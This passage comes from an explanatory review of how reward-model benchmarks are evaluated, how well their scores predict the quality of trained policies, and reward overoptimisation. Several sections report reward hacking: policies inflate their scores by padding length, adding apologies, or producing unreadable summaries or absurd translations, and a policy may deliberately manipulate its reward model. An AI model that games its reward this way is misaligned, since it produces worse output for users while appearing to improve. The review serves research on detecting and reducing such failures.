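| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 76.7 | 95.4 | 95.8 | 78.5 | 83.2 | 70.0 | 37.2 |
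| Claude Opus 4 | 76.5 | 86.2 | 89.5 | 82.7 | 83.7 | 74.9 | 41.9 |

The 86.5 score belongs to an experimental model from 2025. Its regular version scored 84.1, which was still the highest score for a conventional reward model in *Skill-RM*'s June 2026 comparison. The best system in that comparison that judges by written criteria scored 82.3. Many papers now report their own results, so 86.5 may no longer be the record.

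Models with similar average scores can differ widely by domain. QRM-Gemma-2-27B and Claude Opus 4 are almost level overall, but QRM-Gemma scores nine points higher on Focus and five points lower on Math. It is also only 12 points above chance on precise instructions. A developer training a policy for mathematics would do better with Gemini 2.5 Pro than with the overall leader. In VentureBeat's *Your AI models are failing in production*, Lambert, who worked on both versions of RewardBench, advises users to look at the domains they care about instead of a "narrow one-size-fits-all score".

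The average gives the six domains equal weight, although they differ in size. The score for precise instructions is based on only 160 prompts and has a standard error of about four points, so the gap between 37.2 and 41.9 could be due to chance. The standard error of the whole average is about one point. The top model gets about four of the 495 Focus prompts wrong, so a few wrong labels could change how the top models rank on Focus, the domain where nobody checked every item. Scores on Safety and Focus are already close to those on the first RewardBench when it stopped being useful.

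### Right order, wrong distances

Accuracy ignores how far apart the scores are. If one reward model gives four responses 2, 1, 0 and 0, and another gives them 10, 5, 0 and 0, both get the same accuracy. But the second would push a policy much harder towards the top-scoring response, because multiplying every score by five has the same effect as cutting the penalty weight λ to a fifth.

These benchmarks also don't test whether scores are comparable across prompts, which Bradley–Terry training doesn't guarantee. This doesn't matter for best-of-N sampling, which only compares responses to the same prompt, but it does matter if a developer filters training data by discarding every response that scores below 5.

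Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, studied the distances between scores. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. To get similar forecasts from a reward model, one can raise e to the power of each score and divide by the total for the four responses, which extends the Bradley–Terry rule from two options to four. Scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0 become probabilities of 61%, 22%, 8% and 8% that each response is the good one. Scores of 10, 5, 0 and 0 put more than 99% on the first. (The formula printed in the paper divides the scores themselves, which works only if they are already in exponential form.)

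Thies and colleagues sorted these probabilities into ten bands and compared the average probability in each band with the share of responses that were the good one. They left out Ties, which has several right answers. Well-calibrated models also tended to be accurate, but the match was imperfect, closest for Focus and Safety and weakest for Math and precise instructions. They suggest this is because a small slip can make a mathematical answer completely wrong, while an answer can be partly off-topic. They didn't test this explanation, or whether better calibration leads to better policies.

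Calibration is of little use by itself. A reward model that gave every response the same score would assign each one a 25% chance of being the right answer, be right 25% of the time, and count as perfectly calibrated. The study measures calibration against the benchmark's labels, which allow only one right answer per prompt, so it doesn't test whether 61% of people would prefer a response to which the model assigns 61%.

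Wang and colleagues object to giving each response a single score because it hides disagreement between readers. Their reward model produces a distribution of possible scores for each response, and the distribution had more peaks when human annotators disagreed more. But the standard tests still use only the distribution's average.

### One reward model, three verdicts

ArmoRM is an open reward model that calculates 19 separate scores, with names such as helpfulness, safety and verbosity, and combines them into one. It got 90.4% on the first RewardBench. The names suggest that a developer could look at the separate scores to see why a response did well.

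An informal audit compared each of the 19 scores with human choices. A score passed if it favoured the chosen response in at least 65% of pairs and the difference was statistically reliable. On 800 pairs from hh-rlhf, a dataset of human preferences published by Anthropic, only readability passed. The helpfulness score favoured the chosen response 43% of the time and the safety score 52%. On RewardBench, 17 of the 19 passed, and safety reached 85%. On pairs from HelpSteer2, a dataset from Nvidia with separate human ratings for several qualities, every score except readability passed.

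The 800 pairs are weak evidence against ArmoRM. They were the first 800 in the file rather than a random sample. People judged some pairs in the dataset on helpfulness and others on harmlessness, where a helpful answer to a dangerous request should lose. Some of the "failures" weren't failures, because a good measure of verbosity need not predict which answer people prefer. When the auditor chose HelpSteer2 pairs that differed mainly in verbosity, the verbosity score picked the wordier response 95% of the time.

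The helpfulness score is more worrying because, on pairs chosen to differ mainly in helpfulness, it was right less often than the safety score (67% versus 71%). The two scores also tend to rise and fall together, so a developer couldn't be sure that a high safety score was due to safety. RewardBench can't detect this because it evaluates only the combined score.

### One headline number, again

Reward-model researchers have repeated some habits of the BLEU years. For a time they had one public leaderboard with one overall score, and much of its test material came from sets that developers already used. RewardBench 2 has better test material, but its questions and labels are now public too. For example, *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) uses 500 of its items to develop instructions for LLM judges, drops the Ties subset, and reports results on the remaining 1,263. This split is legitimate, but its scores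 aren't comparable with the leaderboard's.

The choice of models to compare against also matters. In October 2026, *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* reported 55.0 on precise instructions, against 41.9 for the best other model in its comparison. The year before, Liu and colleagues had reported 67.8 for a model that the comparison did not include.

Scoring rules can also change how models rank. *IsoVRBench* (2026), which tests reward models for video, counts a tie as an error, whereas most published benchmarks leave ties out. When ties are left out, VisionReward, which ties on 21% of pairs, moves from seventh place to second. *OSReward* (2026) tests language models that judge whether an AI agent completed a task on a computer. Claude Opus 4.8 leads on plain accuracy with 89.7%, but loses the lead under balanced accuracy, which gives successes and failures equal weight. *OSReward*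 concludes that its results identify a top tier of judges but not a single best one.

The outlier problem that Mathur and colleagues found in translation also affects comparisons of reward-model benchmarks. Malik and colleagues tested whether these benchmarks agree by comparing the scores of 17 of their own reward models. RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.97 with the first RewardBench and at 0.89 with the part of the PPE benchmark that uses chatbot users' votes. But three of the 17 models were deliberately bad, trained on reversed preference labels, and one of them scored 6% on RewardBench 2. Leaving those three out of the published figures reduces the first correlation only to about 0.90, but the second drops to about 0.46. So among reward models that a developer might actually use, the two versions of RewardBench largely agree with each other, but RewardBench 2 agrees much less with users'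 votes.

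## Does a higher benchmark score lead to a better trained model?

Reiter complained that researchers had checked BLEU against ratings but almost never against what a system did for its users. The same question for reward-model benchmarks is whether higher-scoring reward models produce better policies. Answering it takes a lot of work, because researchers have to train a separate policy with each reward model and then evaluate every policy. Each study below used between six and 17 reward models to train policies.

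### Simulated truth and real votes

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, avoided human judges by letting one reward model stand in for the truth. They trained ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each on the same preference data with a different share of the labels reversed. Each model took a turn as the "golden" model, whose scores counted as true quality, and the other nine served as imperfect copies of it. That made 90 pairings. For each one, they optimised one policy on the copy and another on the golden model, and calculated how much of the possible improvement the copy had delivered:

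(golden score with the copy − starting score) / (golden score with the golden model − starting score).

If the starting policy scores 2, and training raises its score to 6 with the golden model and to 5 with the copy, then the copy gives three quarters of the possible gain.

Accuracy here means how often a copy ordered RewardBench's responses the same way the golden model did. The rank correlation between accuracy and the outcome was 0.75 for best-of-N sampling and 0.61 for PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm). Copies with nearly the same accuracy often produced policies of quite different quality.

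This setting made it easier in one way for accuracy to predict the quality of the trained model, because the ten reward models shared a base model and differed only through random label errors. Real reward models also have systematic biases. However, Wen and colleagues used no KL penalty, so their policies had more freedom to exploit errors than developers usually allow.

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, had people judge the trained models. They picked nine popular reward models that did well on RewardBench and sampled 16 responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, they labelled the response that a reward model scored highest "chosen" and a response at a random rank "rejected". They then trained the same Llama model on each set of labels with DPO, so the nine policies differed only in which reward model was used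 to label the data. They put the policies on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two unnamed models, and collected 12,190 votes over six days.

The nine policies scored between 1172 and 1216 on the site's scale, so users would prefer the best policy to the worst about 56% of the time. Four of the nine scored slightly below the untrained Llama model's 1178, though within the margin of error. The policy trained with the largest reward model, Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, scored lowest. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the policies' scores.

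Frick and colleagues had also built a benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), partly from 16,038 earlier votes on the same site. A reward model's accuracy on those votes was the best predictor of its policy's score, with a reported correlation of 0.77. They also tested whether each reward model could rank 20 chatbots in the right order overall. This is a system-level test, the kind on which BLEU did best, but the results had almost no relation to the policies' scores. A policy learns from comparisons between single responses, so a reward model that is right only on average helps it little.

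A reward model's average score can hide a weak category that a policy can exploit. A model with accuracies of 70%, 70% and 40% in three categories has the same average as one that gets 60% in all three. When Frick and colleagues replaced the average over categories with a value near the bottom of each model's range, nearly every measure predicted the outcome better, and the correlation for accuracy peaked at 0.80. Nine models are too few to establish an improvement that small. The benchmark, most of the training prompts and the final votes also came from the same website, so the result may not hold for other users.

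### Selecting responses and training on them

Malik and colleagues tested whether RewardBench 2 scores predict how well a reward model performs in both of its main uses. For best-of-N, they sampled 16 responses per prompt from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model from Ai2 that had not yet had preference training, and used each of 113 reward models to select one. The prompts came from seven existing tests of subjects such as maths, coding and factual knowledge. A reward model's average score on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the responses it selected. They deliberately used a weak generator because stronger ones got so many answers right that the choice among 16 hardly mattered. The benchmark may therefore also matter less to a developer with a strong model.

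They then trained the same Tulu model with PPO, using 17 reward models. Before PPO, the model averaged 54.1 on the nine tests they used for this part.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tulu, familiar prompts | 9 | 50 to 69 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Built on Tulu, trained on reversed labels | 3 | 6 to 42 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
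| Built on Tulu, unfamiliar prompts | 2 | 66 to 67 | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| Built on Llama 8B Instruct | 3 | 69 to 73 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

Among the nine reward models in the top row, a 19-point range in benchmark scores made almost no difference to the trained policy. The three built on Llama had the highest benchmark scores and were the best at choosing responses, yet training on them improved the policy by only 0.4 to 2.3 points. Malik and colleagues repeated the mismatched runs with a lighter KL penalty and found the same gap. They also found the pattern with four other sets of benchmark scores, including those from the first RewardBench and PPE. They conclude that the reward model and the policy need to come from the same model family, though the experiment doesn't establish why.

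Across all 17 reward models, the published figures give a correlation of 0.72 between RewardBench 2 scores and PPO results. This correlation depends on the three models with reversed labels, much as some of the correlations that Mathur and colleagues studied depended on one or two broken translation systems. Without those three models, it falls to −0.72, while the correlation between RewardBench 2 scores and best-of-N results for the same 14 models is 0.66. The negative correlation reflects which models the team chose to include and doesn't mean that better scores do harm. Among the nine well-matched models, RewardBench 2 scores and PPO results have no clear relation.

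### The right order can be a weak signal

Best-of-N and the DPO training in the PPE study use only the order of the scores, but reinforcement learning also depends on the differences between them.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, worked out one consequence. They define reward variance as the variance of the scores over the responses that a given policy tends to write. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two responses drawn at random from the policy:

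Var = ½ × average of (r(y) − r(y′))².

Suppose a policy almost always writes one of two responses to a prompt, and two reward models score the possible responses like this:

| Response | How often the policy writes it | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | About half the time | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mediocre | About half the time | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Bad | Almost never | −0.50 | −1.00 |
| Terrible | Almost never | −1.00 | −0.50 |

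Model A ranks all six pairs correctly, so its accuracy is 100%. Model B ranks the terrible response above the bad one, so its accuracy is 83%. But the policy needs to learn to write the good response more often than the mediocre one, and Model A gives the two nearly the same reward. Its reward variance is about 0.000025, compared with 0.25 for Model B.

Razin and colleagues prove that the training time needed for a fixed gain in quality is at least proportional to the variance raised to the power −1/3. Model A's variance is 10,000 times smaller, so its minimum training time is about 22 times longer. Multiplying every score by c multiplies the variance by c², so developers often normalise scores to a common scale first. Rescaling both models to a common range wouldn't help Model A, because they already cover the same range.

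Which reward model is better also depends on the policy being trained. A much weaker policy that wrote mostly bad and terrible responses would learn something useful from Model A, while Model B would train it toward worse responses. A leaderboard gives a single ranking, and Razin and colleagues prove that no single ranking can be right for every starting policy.

Some of the proofs assume a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for every possible response, and all assume exact gradients, which nobody can compute for a real language model. Experiments with models of up to eight billion parameters agreed with the theory. In some experiments, training on an imperfect reward model with high variance even worked better than training on the true reward. But the theory is about the speed of training, and high variance alone doesn't make a reward model good, since a scorer that assigned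 numbers at random would also have high variance.

Model B's one mistake is harmless because it concerns responses that the policy almost never writes. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) builds on this idea by proposing versions of accuracy that account for how much harm each error would do during training, whereas ordinary accuracy treats every wrong ordering as equally harmful. Across datasets and three families of models, the new versions usually correlated better than ordinary accuracy with the quality of the trained policy, but the correlation could still be weak.

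### Responses the benchmark doesn't contain

A benchmark tests a reward model on fixed responses, but a policy's responses change throughout training. One remedy is to test the reward model on responses from the policy it will train. When Wen and colleagues did this instead of using RewardBench's own responses, the correlation fell from 0.75 to 0.64 for best-of-N and rose from 0.61 to 0.65 for PPO.

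The quality of the test responses mattered more than which model wrote them. For best-of-N, the most informative pairs compared a middling response with a poor one. For PPO, they compared a very good response with a middling one, probably because training pushes the policy towards responses that score highly. A benchmark full of obvious errors may therefore be a poor guide to the later stages of training.

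The more prompts Wen and colleagues reworded, the less well accuracy predicted the outcome of PPO, even when the meaning stayed the same. Ranking five responses per prompt instead of two improved the prediction slightly. Calibration error was barely correlated with the outcome (0.17 for best-of-N and 0.06 for PPO). Thies and colleagues had left open whether better-calibrated reward models lead to better policies, and this result gives little reason to think they do.

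A reward model can also choose the right response on a benchmark for reasons that fail later. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies generative reward models, which write out a judgment before choosing between two responses. In its example, a user is upset about freezing during a presentation. One response is sympathetic and happens to use bullet points, and the other is cold. The reward model correctly chooses the sympathetic response, but its stated reason is the bullet points. A policy trained on such judgments could learn to add bullet points.

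One study compared two reward models that were nearly tied on three benchmarks. The two right-hand columns give the share of correct choices whose stated reason was unsound.

| Benchmark | Accuracy, Qwen3-14B | Accuracy, RRM-32B | Unsound, Qwen3-14B | Unsound, RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1 | 74.7 | 40.0 | 59.0 |
| RewardBench 2, as pairs | 87.9 | 88.5 | 20.1 | 36.7 |
| PPE, human preferences | 65.2 | 65.1 | 36.9 | 62.4 |

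Lai and colleagues used each reward model to train a Qwen3-8B policy in the same setup. The reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy's average over eight tests of maths, science, coding and general ability rose from 53.9 to 59.1 with Qwen3-14B as the reward model, but collapsed during training with RRM-32B.

The unsound reasons are a plausible explanation for the collapse, but one pair of reward models isn't enough to confirm it. A language model's stated reason may also differ from what produced its choice. And Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference reasons and judged whether the others matched them, so the measure partly records agreement with Gemini. Still, the two reward models tied on all three benchmarks, so their scores didn't predict the collapse.

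*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which describes the training of a family of reasoning models, also reports that a higher RewardBench score didn't necessarily lead to a better result on ArenaHard, a test of chat quality. A reward model's vulnerability to reward hacking, in which a policy raises its score without giving better answers, mattered more. A policy trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised its score largely by writing longer answers. With a 72-billion-parameter reward model, answer length stayed much more stable, and the policy did about 3% better on a mathematics competition test.

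### Benchmarks for a particular job

General benchmarks may predict poorly because they test the wrong subject. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces CARB, a benchmark of questions about customs, values, safety and idioms in ten cultures, and compares it with M-RewardBench. M-RewardBench is a translation of the first RewardBench, so a coding question in its Korean version doesn't test knowledge of Korean customs.

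Researchers trained a policy with each of 17 reward models, using GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, and tested the policies on three sets of questions about culture. M-RewardBench scores explained less than 10% of the variance in the policies' results, while CARB scores explained more than 60%. This is good evidence for matching the benchmark to the purpose. It doesn't show that CARB is a better benchmark in general, because the researchers chose tests close to CARB's subject and far from M-RewardBench's.

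A close match in subject isn't always enough. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains pairs of generally good responses, only one of which suits the particular user. Ma, Gao and colleagues checked the benchmark with six reward models and a policy of only half a billion parameters. A larger language model marked the policy's answers against each user's stated criteria. The benchmark's rank correlation with these marks was 0.26 for best-of-N and 0.37 for PPO. Two older sets of personalised comparisons had correlations between 0.03 and 0.14.

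Ma and colleagues call accuracy on their benchmark "a faithful predictor" of how a reward model will steer a policy. But randomly ordering six models would give a rank correlation of 0.37 or higher about one time in four. They also support their claim with narrow confidence intervals for each reward model's accuracy, based on 767 to 1,074 questions per subject. Those intervals show that they measured the six accuracies precisely, but not whether the relation between accuracy and policy quality would hold for a seventh reward model.

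The measure of success can be as doubtful as the benchmark. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) built *PRMB*, a benchmark for counselling based on cognitive behavioural therapy, in which the correct answer is the counsellor's original reply. To test its value, they let reward models choose among 16 generated replies and scored the chosen replies with BERTScore, an NLG metric that compares a text with a reference using a language model's representations of the words. The reference was again a counsellor's reply. PRMB had a rank correlation of 0.70 with this outcome, compared with 0.63 for RewardBench 2.

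So Zhou and colleagues validated their reward-model benchmark, PRMB, with BERTScore, a reference-based metric of the type whose failings had led researchers to learned scorers. BERTScore could rate a clumsy reply that echoes the counsellor above a caring one in different words. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that it is a surface-level measure that doesn't fully capture whether a reply is appropriate as therapy, but they consider it good enough for comparing rankings. It also favours PRMB, because both use the same standard for a good reply. The p-values they report are consistent with a sample of nine reward models. With so few models, swapping two neighbours in a ranking could account for the difference between 0.70 and 0.63.

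### How little a handful of models can prove

Suppose a benchmark correlates at 0.8 with policy quality across six reward models. The usual way to find the uncertainty is Fisher's transformation, which turns a correlation r into

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)),

a quantity with a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3) for n models. Here z is 1.10 and the standard error is 0.58. The 95% interval for z runs from −0.03 to 2.23, and converting back gives correlations from about −0.03 to 0.98. The benchmark might be almost perfect or useless.

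The table shows the same calculation for the studies above. The intervals are rougher approximations for the two rank correlations, which come from Zhou and colleagues and Ma and colleagues.

| Study | Reward models | Use of the scores | Measure of success | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | 113 | Best-of-16 | Seven tests | 0.87 | 0.82 to 0.91 |
| Zhang and colleagues, CARB | 17 | GRPO | Tests of cultural knowledge | About 0.77 | 0.46 to 0.91 |
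| Frick and colleagues | 9 | DPO | Users' votes | 0.77 | 0.22 to 0.95 |
| Zhou and colleagues | 9 | Best-of-16 | BERTScore | 0.70 | 0.07 to 0.93 |
| Lai and colleagues, accuracy | 7 | Reinforcement learning | Eight tests | 0.37 | −0.53 to 0.88 |
| Lai and colleagues, accuracy with sound reasons | 7 | Reinforcement learning | Eight tests | 0.95 | 0.68 to 0.99 |
| Ma and colleagues | 6 | PPO | Language model's marks | 0.37 | −0.63 to 0.91 |

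The table omits Wen and colleagues' 90 pairings because they reuse the same ten models and so aren't independent observations. The intervals shown are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats reward models as independent when many share a base model or training data. Some of the correlations are also the highest of many that were computed. Frick and colleagues examined more than 70 combinations of measure and subject over nine reward models, and a search that size would produce a few high values by chance.

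The two rows for Lai and colleagues come from HelpSteer3, and most of the large advantage they show for checking the reasons comes from RRM-32B, the reward model behind the collapse. Across the other six policies, whose test results the paper lists, the correlation for plain accuracy rises to about 0.81, compared with about 0.90 for accuracy with sound reasons. One could reply that leaving out RRM-32B is unfair because predicting a collapse is the most useful thing a benchmark can do, but if it is included, the advantage depends on a single failure.

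A study that observed a correlation of 0.8 would need about 16 reward models to rule out a true correlation below 0.5. Only the experiments by Malik and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues used that many.

### Using benchmarks to discard bad reward models

Reiter concluded that BLEU could screen out bad ideas in machine translation, and the case for reward-model benchmarks is similar. Malik and colleagues describe good benchmark accuracy as necessary but not sufficient for strong RLHF training. Training with the reward model that scored 6% on RewardBench 2 lowered the policy's score from 54.1 to 38.0, and training with the one that scored 22% left it almost unchanged. A developer who checked the benchmark first would have skipped both training runs, and the check takes about eight minutes for a typical reward model with eight billion parameters.

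But both of those models learned from deliberately reversed labels, so they are easy cases. The third such model scored 42% but still improved the policy to 56.4. That matches the best result from the Llama-based reward models, one of which scored 69%. A cut-off strict enough to catch every poor reward model would have to depend on the policy, and RRM-32B would have passed almost any cut-off that Qwen3-14B passed.

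For best-of-N, the evidence supports using a benchmark to choose among reward models as well as to reject the worst. For reinforcement learning, Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy a high-scoring reward model's recipe, meaning its training data and settings, and use it in their own setup instead of downloading the model. A developer could then run short training trials with the few remaining candidates. These trials would also test each reward model on responses from the policy trained with it, and would take far less compute than a full training run for every model on a leaderboard.

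## What happens to a quality score once a system is trained to raise it?

Researchers trained text generators to raise quality scores well before they had reward models. A language model ordinarily learns to predict the next word of human-written text, but researchers graded its output with BLEU or ROUGE. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues removed this mismatch in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015) by training directly on the metrics. They chose BLEU and ROUGE-2, which measures how many of the reference's word pairs the output contains, because they would also test with them.

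Ordinary training adjusts a model in small steps, but a small step usually doesn't change the words the model writes, so its BLEU score stays the same. Ranzato and colleagues therefore used REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning algorithm that needs only a score for the finished text. A model starting from random guesses would almost never write a sentence worth rewarding, so they started with an ordinarily trained model and gradually let it write more of each text on its own. This method beat ordinary training at summarisation, translation and image captioning on the same metrics it was trained to raise.

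### Higher scores, same readers

*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) compared two ensembles of eight English-to-French models, one of which had been trained further to raise a sentence-level version of BLEU. People fluent in both languages rated translations of 500 sentences from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect).

| Source of the translation | BLEU | Average human rating |
|---|---|---|
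| Older phrase-based system | 37.0 | 3.87 |
| Neural models, ordinary training | 40.35 | 4.46 |
| Neural models, further training on the score | 41.16 | 4.44 |
| Human translators | – | 4.82 |

When Google's researchers trained a neural translation system to raise BLEU, its score rose by 0.81 but its human rating didn't move. They suggested that 500 sentences were too few to show a difference, that the gain was too small for people to notice, or that BLEU didn't match what raters saw as quality. The second explanation is quite plausible. The move from the phrase-based system to neural models had added 3.35 points of BLEU and 0.59 to the rating, and at that rate another 0.81 points would have added only about 0.14. So the result doesn't prove that training on BLEU made it a less valid measure, and Mathur and colleagues later found that small BLEU gains often meant nothing anyway. But the researchers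 doubted the benefit enough to leave this training out of their experiments on Google's own, much larger translation data.

The evidence from summarisation is clearer. Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, trained one summariser of news articles only on ROUGE. For another, they mixed the ROUGE goal with ordinary next-word prediction:

loss = γ × (ROUGE loss) + (1 − γ) × (next-word loss).

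The summariser trained only to raise ROUGE scored 41.16 on ROUGE-1, which counts matching single words, compared with 39.87 for the one that combined this with ordinary training and 38.30 for ordinary training alone. The survey *Neural Abstractive Text Summarization with Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (Shi et al., 2018) reports that the ROUGE-only model's summaries were hard to read and that the combined model's were better. The abstract by Paulus and colleagues gives 41.16 as their model's score and then reports that human judges found its summaries better, although that score belongs to the less readable version.

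Paulus and colleagues had expected trouble of this kind, because a system can raise its ROUGE score without writing more readable or relevant summaries. They added next-word prediction to the training objective to keep the summaries close to natural language. The KL penalty in RLHF has a similar purpose.

Even the gains in BLEU may have had little to do with the reward. *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (Choshen, Fox and colleagues, 2020) argues that reinforcement learning helps mainly where a model is already close to the right translation, and suggests that some of the gain comes from a change in the shape of the model's probabilities. Suppose a model gives the right word a 50% chance and splits the rest among several wrong ones. Training that only sharpened its existing preferences might raise the right word to 70%. Translations sampled from the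 model would then score higher, even though the model had learned nothing new about translation. Researchers can test for this by repeating the training with an uninformative reward, such as the same score for every output.

### From overlap scores to learned ones

Metrics that learned from human ratings looked like better targets. Gehrmann gives the example of BLEURT, published in 2020. The WMT contest tested it as a metric, and Shu and colleagues then tried it as a training reward in 2021. Gehrmann says metrics that compare meaning greatly reduced reward hacking, because a system could no longer do well by producing relevant words without fluent sentences. But they did not end it, and *Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 study in which systems optimised for BLEURT could produce absurd translations with high scores.

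Stiennon and colleagues compared an older metric, ROUGE, with their reward model as targets for optimization. They used each to pick summaries by best-of-N and asked people to judge the results. Quality peaked sooner and at a lower level with ROUGE. But when they trained policies harder against the reward model, people's opinion of the summaries also improved at first and then worsened, even though the reward model predicted further improvement.

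### The rise and fall of true quality

Mapping that rise and fall in detail would take a very large number of human judgments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a "gold" reward model of six billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on most of those labels. They then optimised policies against each proxy and took the gold model's scores for the responses as the measure of their true quality. Wen and colleagues later used the same design in their study of accuracy.

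Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. For best-of-N, the divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N, using natural logarithms. They found that true reward followed a different curve for each method:

best-of-N: true reward = d(a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: true reward = d(a − b × log d).

Here *a* sets how fast quality rises at first, and *b* sets how strongly errors in the proxy pull it back down. Both depend on the reward model and its training data.

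With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.2, the best-of-N curve is d − 0.2d². Its slope is 1 − 0.4d, so it peaks where d = 2.5.

| d | KL divergence | N | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 4 | 147 | 1.20 |
| 2.5 | 6.25 | 1,400 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 9 | 22,000 | 1.20 |
| 4 | 16 | 24 million | 0.80 |
| 5 | 25 | 200 billion | 0 |

At d = 5, the selected responses are no better than the policy's ordinary ones. The proxy's score keeps rising roughly in line with d, so a developer who watched only that score would see no warning. In this example, choosing among 16 responses gives a d of about 1.35 and a true reward of 0.99, well before the peak. A benchmark that predicts best-of-16 results may therefore be of little use for predicting what happens under heavier optimisation.

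The reinforcement learning curve falls more gradually after its peak. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, it peaks at about d = 2.7 and returns to zero at about d = 7.4. Gao and colleagues warn that this formula probably fails very close to the starting policy, where it implies an infinite slope. They had better evidence for the best-of-N formula, which they chose after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples and which then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

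Larger proxies had a smaller b, so true quality held up better under optimisation. A proxy trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons was hardly better than chance. The larger of the two policy sizes tested gained less from optimisation, but its true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

The commonly used KL penalty let the policy reach a higher proxy score at a given distance from its starting point, but not a higher true score. Its effect on true reward was like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result could depend on their training settings, and they tested reinforcement learning with only one algorithm, PPO.

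Reinforcement learning also moved the policy much further than best-of-N did for the same improvement, so a KL limit that is safe for one method can't simply be applied to the other.

### Why quality falls instead of levelling off

Goodhart's law covers several effects, the mildest of which is noise. Suppose a proxy's score equals true quality plus an independent random error, both normally distributed with the same variance. A response that scores 2 points above average is then, on average, only 1 point better than average, and the other point is error. Choosing higher-scoring responses still improves quality, but by less than the scores suggest, so this kind of noise can explain disappointing gains but not a decline in quality.

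Gao and colleagues blame the fall mainly on responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were better throughout that data, the reward model learns to score length highly, and a policy can then write answers far longer than any in the data. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) also describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies, which a policy can add to almost any answer.

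A feature can also accompany quality without causing it. If informative answers tend to be long, padding an uninformative answer raises its score without improving it. Finally, a policy may deliberately manipulate its reward model. Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 models were too weak to do this and warned that their curves may not hold for models that can.

Retraining the reward model on fresh human labels should help with unfamiliar responses. If a developer retrains it k times at equal intervals, and a and b stay the same each time, the reinforcement learning formula gives an extra b × d × log k of true reward. Gao and colleagues derived this result but didn't test it, and it can hold only up to some number of rounds. Retraining also doesn't reduce the part of the problem that comes from noise.

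Their experiments leave out labeling errors, because the gold model's labels are correct by definition. Human judges can pick a response that only appears to be what they want, and a policy trained on their choices can exploit those mistakes as well.

### What newer work has found

Overoptimisation also occurs in training methods that don't use a separate reward model, such as DPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences as the measure of true quality and found that the reinforcement learning curve fitted the results well. A quadratic curve in d fitted about equally well, so the exact formula is less certain than the rise and fall in quality. Correcting for length during training didn't remove the problem and may have made it worse.

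Gao and colleagues found that more preference data helped, but they couldn't find a clean rule for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They write M for the number of comparisons and K for the KL divergence that a developer allows. In their model, the best achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

√(min(log M, K)).

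The smaller of the two quantities sets the limit. If K is small, the policy can't move far enough to use what the reward model has learned. If K is large, the data are the constraint, because M comparisons can identify good responses only among the limited number they cover. The advice is to let K grow with the logarithm of M. A smaller K wastes some of the data, and a larger one risks overoptimisation.

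Extra data increases the gain only slowly because of the logarithm. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 would raise it by about 40%, and then doubling the data would add less than 3%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak true reward, while a straight line in M explained only 57.1%. But log M alone explained 99.0%, so the evidence for slow growth is much stronger than the evidence for the square root. For the two larger proxies, √(log M) did fit better than log M when the preference labels contained no noise.

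These gains are also a best case. The researchers used the gold model's scores to find the peak, and a developer has no gold model to find it with. They imitated reinforcement learning by reweighting responses from the starting policy instead of training a new one, and they suggest testing human preferences and real policy training next.

### Testing reward models for overoptimisation

Wen and colleagues had concluded that accuracy alone may not fully reflect overoptimisation. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, looked for a benchmark that would reflect it better. They used 14 reward models that other teams had released and tested them on mathematics problems, where whether the answer was correct could serve as the measure of true quality.

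They first measured how badly each reward model misled best-of-N selection. They fitted one curve to the reward model's scores and one to true quality as N grew, then calculated

γ = area between the two curves / area under the true curve.

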